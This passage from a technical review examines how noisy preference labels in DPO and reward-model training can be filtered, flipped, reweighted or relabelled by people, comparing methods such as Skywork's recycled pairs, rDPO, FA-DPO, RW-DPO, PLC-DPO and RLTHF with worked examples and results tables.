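| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix-170k | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With 17,000 pairs restored | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With 3,000 more restored | 56.04 | 62.05 |

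For both models, restoring 20,000 discarded pairs helped more than the original filtering had. The last 3,000 pairs made up less than 2% of the final dataset but added 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

A filter can also improve results on separate datasets but not on a mixture of them. The reward-model filter had improved each of the five datasets separately, but when the team pooled them and applied only that filter, Llama scored 51.74, below its 53.96 with unfiltered TuluDPO, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 22.7 to 13.8. Without a score for the unfiltered pool, it is unclear how much of the decline came from the filter and how much from mixing the datasets. Checking the share of each task before and after filtering takes little effort and would reveal the problem in either case.

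### Overconfident scores and missing minorities

Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed answers to a certain kind of question, 40% prefer short ones, and everyone labels honestly. A filter based on a reward model trained on these labels will mostly flag the minority's labels. If it removes 80% of those and 10% of the majority's, then 54 labels for detail and 8 for brevity remain out of every 100, and support for detailed answers appears to rise from 60% to 87%.

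In general, if a filter removes a share D of the minority's labels and a share F of the majority's, it raises the margin that a model learns by

ln[(1 − F) / (1 − D)].

Here the margin rises from 0.4 to 1.9. The cleaned data will look more consistent and a new reward model will fit it better, even though the filter removed no mistakes.

Random errors make preferences look weaker than they are, so some increase in their estimated strength can be useful. Deng and colleagues call this weakening parameter shrinkage and argue that keeping large-margin pairs offsets it. They also warn that if a model can rank every remaining pair correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making the scores more extreme, so training has to stop early or penalize large values.

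Two experiments show signs of overconfidence. In Zhang's test of the highest-influence third, the average margin on test pairs kept growing while the loss on those pairs rose. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the ten-reward-model experiment, reports that validation loss also rose after training on only the tenth of HH-RLHF with the largest margins. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model whose loss rises while its average margin grows is probably making some of its mistakes with more confidence. Both groups call the result overfitting, but neither experiment measured calibration directly.

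Strong preferences can also make a model's predictions about other pairs unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) used DPO to train models on preferences among dogs, cats and birds, with one preference fixed at 99% and another varied. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if dogs beat cats 99% of the time and cats beat birds 1% of the time, dogs should beat birds 50% of the time. If cats beat birds 5% of the time instead, dogs should beat birds 84% of the time. When dogs beat cats only 60% of the time, the same change raises the predicted rate at which dogs beat birds by about six percentage points.

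Win rates and most benchmarks cannot detect overconfidence because they measure which response wins, not how confident the reward model was. Lin's accuracy result does not rule it out either, since a model can rank more pairs correctly and still be overconfident. A direct test would collect all the pairs on which the model predicts, say, a 70% preference and check whether about 70% of annotators agree. The test pairs need several votes each and must come from the unfiltered data, because a filtered test set would lack the close calls.

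Direct measurements of lost minority judgements are harder to find. Ghafouri's experiment with removing inconsistent annotators showed that deciding whose labels to drop can change what a model learns from a dataset. A related problem is that a reward model that performs well elsewhere may rank responses differently from the people who labelled the dataset. In Deng's HH-RLHF results, the 2,000 pairs that the public reward model rated highest gave a win rate of 82.3%, slightly below the 84.3% from random pairs, while those that the small model trained on HH-RLHF rated highest gave 92.3%. If a team has kept annotator identities, it can check whether the filter flags some groups of annotators much more often than others.

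### The missing comparison with repair

In their main experiments, Deng, Zhang and Djuhera compared filtered datasets with full datasets and other selections, but did not train on discarded pairs after flipping or relabeling them. Their results show that discarding suspect pairs can be better than keeping them unchanged, but not that discarding is the best use of them. Skywork, by contrast, did compare filtered data with corrected data.

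Comparing discarding only with keeping can hide a better option. In the earlier worked example with 80% flag precision, discarding nearly doubled the number of effective pairs, but flipping or relabelling the same pairs would have done better still. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the lowest-margin fifth of HH-RLHF, with its labels flipped, performed about as well as models trained on normal data. Discarding that fifth would have lost pairs that, once flipped, were nearly as useful as the rest.

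For other discarded pairs, flipping would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained models on only the pairs their method had dropped. In 11 of 12 tests, the trained model still beat the starting model, with win rates between 55% and 64%. The discarded labels were therefore more often helpful than harmful, and flipping all of them would probably have made the model worse.

Under the effective-pairs formula, pairs that are useful alone can still lower the result when added to the rest, because labels that are right only slightly more often than wrong can add more noise than signal. Such pairs are candidates for a lower weight or a second judgement. The dropped group probably also contained some wrong labels worth correcting, which the group's average result cannot show.

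### Why cheap synthetic pairs make discarding look better

Most of these studies use UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses and labels came from AI models. A team using such data can produce far more pairs than it needs and keep the best. In their main comparison, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and used only two in each training set. In one experiment, Deng's team had models answer 20,000 prompts in each round of training and kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs.

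Filtering this heavily would be very expensive with human labels. If a team keeps only 10% of a dataset, each usable pair costs ten times as much, so it would have to buy 60,000 pairs to end up with 6,000.

| Price per label | Cost of 60,000 labels | Cost per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (AI) | $600 | $0.10 |
| $0.70 (crowd worker) | $42,000 | $7 |
| $20 (expert) | $1.2 million | $200 |

Even if the team already owns the 60,000 pairs, the value of a repair depends on the price of new ones. At a cent per pair, a team doesn't need to repair a doubtful pair, because a new one costs about as much as a second AI judgement. At $20 per pair, a team that discards a pair it could have corrected for less may have to pay the full price to replace it.

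The savings these studies report are mostly in computing. For Llama-3.1-8B, Djuhera's smaller dataset cut training time on eight GPUs from 11 hours to 8. That saving is small compared with the cost of collecting 80,000 expert comparisons.

Synthetic data is also more repetitive. On one synthetic version of UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues matched the full set's results with 3,000 selected pairs, a twentieth of the data, after they lowered β, the constant in the DPO loss. Pairs from the same generator can often replace one another, but a specialist's judgement on a rare medical question may have no substitute in the dataset.

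The way these experiments measure success may also favour filtering. When one AI model labels the pairs, another filters them, and a third judges the result, all three may be biased towards the same style of answer. A filter that strengthens that style will then raise the win rate whether or not people prefer the new answers. Djuhera's benchmarks depend less on an AI judge's preferences, and removing contradicted pairs produced smaller but consistent gains on them, including with the human-labelled HelpSteer data.

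The value of a pair depends partly on the model, so a team that leaves a pair out of one training run should still keep it. A later model may learn from it, and a better filter may show that the label was right.

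## Flipping or reweighting pairs without new human labels

Skywork's filter discarded 14 million preference pairs. Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and trained on them, at no further annotation cost. Other researchers keep the dataset unchanged and modify the loss, so that a doubtful label has less influence on training or is treated as reversed. Both approaches use a model to identify doubtful labels, so the repair depends on that model's accuracy.

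### Skywork's recycled pairs

The project began with 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources. Over 99% of them contained text written by language models. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people verified some labels, and AI judges labelled further pairs using similar verified pairs as a guide. The second stage automatically checked the rest with two reward models, a "gold" model trained only on human-verified pairs and the best model from the first stage. The project kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or the AI judges. This left 26 million pairs.

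Liu's team trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model on those 26 million pairs and another on the same pairs plus flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, with gains on all seven. Accuracy on comparisons in which the worse answer is better presented rose from 86.5% to 93.5%, one of the largest gains. If many of the discarded labels had favored the better-presented but worse answer, flipping them would have added training examples of this kind.

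The researchers made a closer comparison using an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. After each of eight rounds in the first stage, they trained models on the original data, the filtered data, and the filtered data plus flipped pairs. They repeated the two filtered conditions without any human guidance.

| Stage | Original | Filtered | Filtered + flipped | Filtered, no humans | Filtered + flipped, no humans |
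|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, discarding suspect pairs had added 6.8 points over keeping them by round 8, and flipping them instead added another 4.0. Without human guidance, discarding added 2.0 points and flipping 0.3. Averaged over the starting point and all eight rounds, flipping added 3.9 points with human guidance and subtracted 0.3 points without it.

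Flipping also enlarges the training set, which could account for part of the gain but not all of it. The original data contained the same discarded pairs with their labels unchanged, and it gave the lowest scores in most rounds. In the automatic stage, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the model above its initial score. Liu's team did not compare flipped pairs with new, correctly labeled ones, so it remains unclear whether the two are equally useful.

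The researchers also asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They repeated the test with two older reward models as the filter.

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models combined | 86% | 92% |

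The last column is in effect the flag precision of each filter. At 92%, flipping is clearly the best option without new human labels. If the rates in the last row held throughout the dataset, the 26 million kept pairs would amount to 13.5 million effective pairs, and adding all 14 million flipped pairs would raise that to 23.2 million. At 60%, flipping improves the labels but probably adds too little signal to be better than discarding the flagged pairs.

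Liu and colleagues still call the improvement "purely empirical". They lacked the budget to check the flipped pool thoroughly, and they warn that it may contain noisy or unrepresentative preferences. They also stress that some discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

The source of the wrong labels matters to a team with expensive human labels. Liu's team put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the automatic stage corrected labels from AI models and other automatic sources. The 2.8-point gain is therefore mostly evidence about repairing synthetic data with a model trained on careful human judgements. The first-stage results include human-labelled pairs, but mixed with synthetic ones.

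### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

If a team doesn't trust any filter enough to flip labels, it can correct the loss instead. The ordinary loss at margin m is ℓ(m), and its steepness, 1 − σ(m), is the strength of the pair's push toward a higher margin. A negative push lowers the margin.

Label smoothing, which DPO users call conservative DPO or cDPO, treats every label as wrong with probability e:

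(1 − e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m).

This reduces the push to 1 − σ(m) − e. When e is 20%, the push is zero at a margin of 1.39 and negative above that, so no single label can produce an extreme preference.

The robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, called rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of labels are reversed at random, the average of this loss over correct and reversed labels equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. This average is (1 − e) times the loss for a correct label plus e times the loss for a reversed one. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(m). The push becomes 1 − σ(m) + e/(1 − 2e), which is larger than the ordinary push at every margin.

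The two corrections therefore move DPO's margin in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A and 30% of labels are reversed at random, so that only 66% of the labels favour A. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO's best margin depends on the share of noisy labels that favour A. That margin is ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 here, while clean labels would give ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The robust loss restores it to 2.20. Smoothing lowers it to 0.26, because it gives 30% weight to the opposite of each label, on top of the reversals already in the data.

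All three margins are positive, so with enough data each method ranks A first. Applying the same correction to every pair can restore the strength of a preference, but it cannot identify which labels are wrong. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with randomly reversed labels, ordinary training and the robust loss recovered the direction of the true preferences equally well, but the robust loss came much closer to their strength.

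### A separate correction for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair i its own probability of reversal, eᵢ. Under their method, FA-DPO, the probability of the recorded label is

(1 − eᵢ) σ(m) + eᵢ σ(−m),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The push becomes

(1 − 2eᵢ) σ(m) σ(−m) / [(1 − 2eᵢ) σ(m) + eᵢ].

A pair's effect on training is zero when eᵢ, the estimated probability that its label is reversed, is 50%, and the effect reverses when eᵢ is higher. A small logistic regression estimates eᵢ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and their DPO scores. For each measure, it uses the average of the two values and the size of the difference between them. The method first trains the language model for a while, then alternates between updating the regression and the language model.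 Xu and colleagues prove that the method can match training on clean data if the estimated reversal probabilities are accurate.

RW-DPO, the October 2026 method whose flags were right at most half the time on a language model, uses the same formula with a reliability weight w in place of 1 − eᵢ. At w = 1 the pair trains as in ordinary DPO, at w = 1/2 it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is reversed. RW-DPO estimates w from how strongly the model contradicts the label. Without a penalty, the best fit would set w to 0 for every pair with a negative margin, reversing every label the model disagreed with. Luo's team prevents this by penalizing weights that move away from 1.

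To calculate the weight, RW-DPO divides the margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, giving z. Pairs with z above a cut-off of −c keep their full weight. Below it, the first update is

w = λ(1 + a) / [2a(1 + λ)], where a = tanh(|z|/2) and λ = exp(c) − 1.

Once a pair's weight has fallen, later updates penalize the pair less, so its weight can fall further. Depending on the settings, the weight either settles above zero or drops to zero.

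Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, a paper from August 2026, sort each pair into three states: clean, flip and tie. They subtract the running average from the margin and divide by the running standard deviation. In their default settings, the resulting z gives the states these scores:

- clean: ln k₁ + z/0.55
- flip: ln k₂ − z/0.55
- tie: ln k₃ − |z|/1.15

The constants k are starting weights. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to sum to one gives the weights q, and the corrected loss is

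q_clean ℓ(m) + q_flip ℓ(−m) + q_tie log(1 + exp|m|).

The last term discourages a large margin in either direction. PLC-DPO mixes this corrected loss with the ordinary one. The corrected loss has zero weight for the first 7% of training. Its weight can later reach 85%, and is smaller when no state clearly dominates.

### What the methods do to one suspect pair

Suppose a pair has a margin of −2, meaning the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Suppose also that margins in the dataset average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that PLC-DPO gives its three states equal starting weights. For RW-DPO, the cut-off is 0.85, the value Luo's team used on a language model.

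| Method | Setting for this pair | Push toward the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Label trusted | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 20% noise | 0.68 |
| Robust loss | 20% noise | 1.21 |
| FA-DPO | 20% chance of reversal | 0.23 |
| FA-DPO | 70% chance of reversal | −0.06 |
| RW-DPO | Weight of 0.78 after one update | 0.20 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% flip | 0.04 |
| Flipped label | Ordinary loss | −0.12 |

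The robust loss pushes the model hardest toward the suspect label because its correction works only on average over many pairs. FA-DPO reduces this push by almost three quarters, even with only a 20% chance that the label is reversed, because it also counts the model's disagreement as evidence against the label.

PLC-DPO's net update is near zero although the label is almost certainly reversed. The ordinary loss, still weighted at 15%, pushes strongly toward the recorded label, while the reversed loss pushes only weakly because the model already prefers the other response. With these weights fixed, the margin would settle at about −1.7.

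Flipping changes a push of 0.88 toward the wrong response into a push of 0.12 toward the better one. Discarding the pair would also remove the 0.88, so flipping adds little once a model has learned to prefer the better response. Skywork flipped its pairs before training a new model. At a margin of zero, a flipped pair pushes toward the better response with a force of 0.5, so the new model can still learn from it.

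### PLC-DPO's results

Cho's team compared PLC-DPO with DPO on 57 combinations of training dataset, language model and benchmark. PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5%, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The paper calls that method rDPO but cites a study of length bias in DPO as its source, so it may not be the robust loss described above.

The average combines very different results across datasets. PLC-DPO won 60.7% of comparisons after training on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset with improved chosen responses. On two comparatively clean datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, it won 50.6% and 50.2%, practically the same as DPO.

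The researchers then reversed labels at random in those two clean datasets. One competing method, ROPO, filters out or down-weights suspect pairs but never reverses them. The table gives average win rates on three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same data.

| Training data | ROPO (no reversals) | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar, unchanged | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% reversed | 56.5 | 56.5 |
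| Nectar, 30% reversed | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, unchanged | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% reversed | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% reversed | 68.7 | 69.5 |

On the corrupted data, reversing labels was at most three points better than a method that could only discard or down-weight them. The difference was largest on the unchanged Nectar data, where ROPO did serious damage and PLC-DPO did none.

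Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four benchmarks.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| No tie state | 57.6 |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, no reversal | 53.4 |
| No flip state | 51.6 |
| No warm-up or confidence check | 48.9 |

Removing the flip state lowered performance by 7.4 points, but this doesn't show that reversing a label is better than ignoring it. Without that state, a pair can only be clean or tied, and for a negative margin the tie loss equals the ordinary DPO loss. The reduced version therefore trains on contradicted labels at full weight. The version that lowers the weight of uncertain pairs is a fairer comparison, though a confidently contradicted label may not count as uncertain.

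The researchers reported the four benchmarks on which the versions differed most clearly, which also favours the full method. On two others, the same model won only 42.5% and 45.8% of comparisons against DPO. Some differences may be noise, since in a separate test with three random seeds, the win rate on an 80-prompt benchmark had a standard deviation of seven points.

### RW-DPO with 10–30% of labels reversed

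Luo's team also measured win rates in the UltraFeedback experiment where they measured RW-DPO's flag precision. They used two passes through the data and three random seeds for each noise rate. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
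|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Scores for both methods that correct individual pairs held steady, while DPO's fell by more than 15 points. Smoothing did worse than no correction, even though the researchers supplied the true noise rate. This result fits the calculation in which smoothing weakened an already weakened preference. The robust loss recovered about 85% of the score lost to noise when 10% of labels were reversed, but only 59% when 20% were reversed and 35% when 30% were.

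The reason the pair-level methods work is less clear. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO even when nobody had reversed any labels. UltraFeedback may already have contained enough errors for correction to help. Cho's team found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels. The methods may also help more generally, such as by keeping the model from fitting every label too closely.

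When Luo's team applied its sorting formula to the finished models, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on reversed pairs, the same shares that random selection would give. RW-DPO applied less than half as much correction and put 26% to 51% of it on reversed pairs. The two methods' win rates were almost the same, so better targeting had no visible effect on the final model in this test.

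Both methods also need a model that has already learned something. After one pass through the data, they averaged only about 39 on the corrupted labels, though the other methods averaged around 30.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the 26 million filtered pairs, judged both sets of experiments. As a check, Cho's team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare some answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. On 200 prompts from one benchmark, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons against DPO, and ROPO won 56.5%. On 80 prompts from another, PLC-DPO won 61.25% and ROPO won 55%.

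### Why RW-DPO lowers the weight of suspect pairs

RW-DPO can fully reverse a label, but Luo and colleagues chose settings that prevent this for the language model. Their cut-off keeps every pair's weight at about 0.54 or higher, so even the most suspect label still pushes training slightly in its original direction.

Low flag precision explains why RW-DPO reweights flagged pairs instead of flipping them. Only 24% of flagged labels were wrong at 10% noise, 40% at 20%, and 50% at 30%, so flipping them would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed. For the flagged pairs, the effective-pairs formula suggests relative weights of about 0.6, 0.3, and almost zero at the same three noise rates, whereas flipping would require negative weights.

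Reversal was seldom the best choice even in simulations, where the flags were far more precise. When Luo's team tuned the settings on clean validation data, the tuning mostly favoured lower weights, because reversing a few correct labels did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good. Different settings reversed 85% of wrong labels with 99% precision when every error was on a pair with a true margin of at least 4.5, but they reversed only 27% when the errors included pairs with margins as low as 1.5.

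### Whether a model entrenches its own biases

A model that has learned its annotators' bias will flag the labels that contradict that bias. For example, if 70 of 100 labels favour a confident but wrong answer, the model will flag the 30 correct labels.

| Treatment of the 30 correct labels | Net support for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Keep | 40 |
| Count as half | 55 |
| Discard | 70 |
| Flip | 100 |

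Every repair makes the bias worse. Flipping pairs does the most damage, and lowering their weight does the least because it keeps some evidence against the majority's mistake.

Cho's team looked for this kind of self-confirmation in PLC-DPO. With 20% of labels reversed at random, the average flip weight was 0.47 on reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. A reversed pair had a higher flip weight than an unaltered one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the ordinary training phase from 7% to 30% did not change that figure. The first fifth of training, when the model had learned least, accounted for only 1.9% of the correction. These checks suggest that early mistakes do not compound, at least when label errors are random.

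On unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, the flip weight also predicted which labels an independent reward model would reject, ranking a rejected label above an accepted one 78% of the time. This is better evidence because the labels were not artificially corrupted. But the same reward model, from Skywork, also scored the final answers. If it and the model in training both favored some style, their agreement would hide the bias.

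Cho's team also reversed the labels of difficult pairs, a harder test than random reversals. With 5% of labels reversed, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the reversed pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so the method put more weight on flipping original labels than false ones. At 20% it could not distinguish the two groups, and at 30% it did slightly better than chance.

Luo's team simulated a bias more directly by making reversals more likely on comparisons with a certain feature unrelated to true quality. They then measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones, where zero degrees would mean a perfect match.

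| Labels reversed | DPO | RW-DPO | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

RW-DPO reduced the error a little at low noise rates but did not reduce it at 40%. Even so, it had the lowest average angle of the methods tested. The paper also describes a theoretical case in which a minority of systematically reversed preference pairs pulls ordinary DPO toward the wrong preferences. RW-DPO starts from that DPO model and stays near it.

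More elaborate models of error do not necessarily solve the problem. FA-DPO lets the chance of reversal depend on a pair's features, but not on which response the annotator chose. It can therefore represent annotators who make more mistakes on long answers, but not annotators who wrongly favour the longer of two. Qu and colleagues allow different error rates in the two directions and learn the weights without clean labels, choosing those that keep the model's preferences stable after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. However, a model that always prefers the longer response would also keep the same preferences after translation.

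Skywork's results are the clearest evidence that the danger arises in practice and that outside judgements can reduce it. Flipping added nothing on average when only AI models decided which labels to reverse, but it added about four points when human-verified pairs were used to guide the AI judges and train the gold model. A team can also detect the problem by auditing the flagged pairs and grouping the results by response length, subject and annotator. If the original labels in a group are mostly right, the team should keep them, however strongly the model's scores favour the opposite labels.

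## Paying people to relabel selected pairs

Human-verified pairs made Skywork's flips far more useful, but few teams can afford to have people recheck every pair. They can instead pay people to relabel only the pairs where a new judgement is likely to correct a wrong label. The benefit depends on which pairs they select and whether the new judgement is more accurate than the old one.

### Targeted relabelling with RLTHF

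Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method from Microsoft in which an AI model labels every pair and people correct a small share. They designed it for companies that customize models on private data, which only the customer's own experts may read in full. The method, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works as follows:

1. Have an AI model label every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
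2. Train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by margin.
3. Flip the pairs with the most negative margins without asking anyone.
4. Have people judge the next most contradicted pairs.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels and on the AI labels with high margins, leaving out the doubtful ones in between. Count each human label four times.
6. Score all the pairs with the new model and repeat.

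The method decides which pairs to flip by finding the margin above which the model strongly agrees with the labels. If that margin is 3, it flips the labels on pairs with margins below −3, and people relabel pairs starting just above −3. The researchers left out more of the doubtful AI labels in early rounds and fewer in later ones, when the remaining labels were cleaner.

In the main experiment, the method was applied to a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. For the same number of human labels, using a quarter gave better results than using the full dataset, but an eighth contained too little variety.

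| | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Share with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after relabelling the full dataset and retraining | 91.8% | 89.6% |

Six percent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 pairs. At $20 per expert judgement, relabelling them would cost about $193,000, compared with $3.2 million for the full dataset.

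Xu and colleagues also tried replacing randomly chosen AI labels with human ones. With 6% human labels, RLTHF's gain in accuracy per label was 15.9 times that of random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times on Reddit summaries. Random selection does badly because most of the labels it replaces are already right. If a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, only a quarter of the pairs in a random 6% sample, or 1.5% of the dataset, need correcting.

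These ratios overstate the benefit of selection because the random version also lacked the flipping, the filtering and the extra weight on human labels. The researchers tested some of these parts separately over five rounds, starting with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
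| Selected human labels, no filtering or extra weight | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Carefully selected human labels added about one point on their own, and more when the researchers also removed doubtful AI labels and gave the human ones more weight. Nobody tested whether randomly selected human labels would have helped as much with the same changes.

The effective-pairs formula would give an error-free label about twice the weight of one that is right 75% of the time. RLTHF gave its human labels four times the weight of the others, which worked better than equal weight or eight times the weight. The formula's weight may be too low here because it assumes that the relabelled pairs resemble the rest. In RLTHF they come from the cases the AI labeller handles worst, where a few human labels have to outweigh many similar mistakes.

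### What RLTHF counted as a human label

The "human" labels in the RLTHF experiment came from the existing datasets rather than from new annotators, and the method used a few more of them in each round. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that didn't match its prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments.

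Their reason was that mistakes in the public datasets are mixed up with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. They expected annotators to make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to judge. They also showed that the flips helped. A language model trained on the flipped HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%.

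But the flipping makes the 6–7% result much weaker as evidence about human effort. Creating the reference labels required all the human labels, so the 6% that RLTHF used already reflected information from the other 94%. The reference labels were also unusually easy for a reward model to learn, because the flipping had removed every label that did not fit another reward model's predictions. The 89.6% accuracy therefore measures how well RLTHF recovered that model's version of human preferences. Real annotators would have given less consistent labels, especially on the hard pairs.

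Suppose half of the AI labels in the selected group are wrong. If annotators relabeled 1,000 of these pairs without error, the number of wrong labels among them would fall from 500 to zero. If the annotators erred 25% of the time, it would fall only to 250, and RLTHF would then count each of those wrong labels four times.

The experiment still suggests that, if reviewers are accurate, a small number of human labels on contradicted pairs can help a lot when the team also filters the rest. Working in batches helps too. After four rounds, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher than when the method used all the human labels at once. Dividing the labels into many small batches brought no clear benefit, and the researchers suggest using about two.

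### Giving annotators more information

Liu and colleagues at Skywork collected new human judgements and tested what made the judgements useful. In the first round, they checked pairs in different ways, added them to a seed dataset, and measured the resulting reward model. When AI judges did all the checking, without human examples to guide them, the average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 point.

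The team then had the same annotators work on three similar sets of pairs, with different help for each set.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain over the seed data |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI models and rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

AI models wrote the guidance, which covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge the pair. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions, and they had an AI model run any code. They could not simply copy an AI verdict, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

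Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, as could much of the difference between 0.4 and 1.1. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be chance, but it also includes the effect of AI labels, because the rest of the pipeline used the human-labelled pairs to guide AI judges. A separate ablation attributes 2.3 of the 3.2 points to human checking and 0.9 to that guidance.

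Annotators who relabel a pair often repeat the original mistake unless they have more time or information than the first annotator had. Suppose a response contains a persuasive false claim that 70% of readers believe. A new annotator who sees only the two responses will also choose that response 70% of the time, and a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time. Paying for more votes makes the wrong label more likely, but a single annotator who looks up the claim can correct the label.

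Giving annotators extra help can justify paying more per judgement. In the earlier example with 40% flag precision, a new label was worth 1.7 new pairs if it was wrong 16% of the time, and 2.7 if it was wrong 5% of the time. If a search tool and a few more minutes reduce the error rate that much, a team can pay about 60% more per judgement and get the same value for money.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

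An AI judge costs about a cent per judgement, so a team can use it on every flagged pair and pay people to relabel only the pairs it is likely to get wrong. In Liu's comparison, people without AI tools beat AI judges by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Replacing 100 AI labels with human labels would therefore avoid about twice as many errors on subjective pairs as on objective ones, although some of those errors may be differences in taste.

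Liu and colleagues also found some pairs too difficult for anyone but an expert. They couldn't afford experts, so AI models with tools were their only practical choice. A team that already employs specialists could reserve them for those pairs.

A router can automatically choose which items to send to people. The one in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, a 2026 paper on product annotation in e-commerce, estimates whether an AI model can answer directly, should reason first, or is too unreliable either way, in which case a person should decide. The team sets the share of items that people review and watches how accuracy changes with it. The router has to learn from human-labelled examples, so the paper does not recommend it over other approaches when a team would have to buy all those labels. The paper also deals with written rules, which are usually more clear-cut than preferences.

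Another approach is to send a pair to a person when the AI judge is unsure. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an existing method that does this and sets the confidence threshold to achieve a target rate of agreement with people. The paper also explains that adding more AI judges may not help, because two judges with different names or prompts can give nearly the same verdicts. When they do, the second judge adds almost no information, and the money is better spent on a person.

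*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for dividing a fixed budget between preferences over AI outputs and correct answers from people. This choice also arises when both responses in a flagged pair are poor, since paying an expert to write a good response may be better than paying for another preference judgement.

### Choosing pairs before paying for labels

A team can also avoid buying uninformative labels by generating several responses to each prompt, predicting which comparisons will be most useful, and paying people to judge only those. Researchers disagree about whether to pair responses that seem close in quality or far apart.

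Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, favoured close pairs. They generated eight responses to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs, and used a DPO-trained model to predict the margins. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest margins worked worst. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also argues for near-ties, on the grounds that ambiguous comparisons give the most informative answers.

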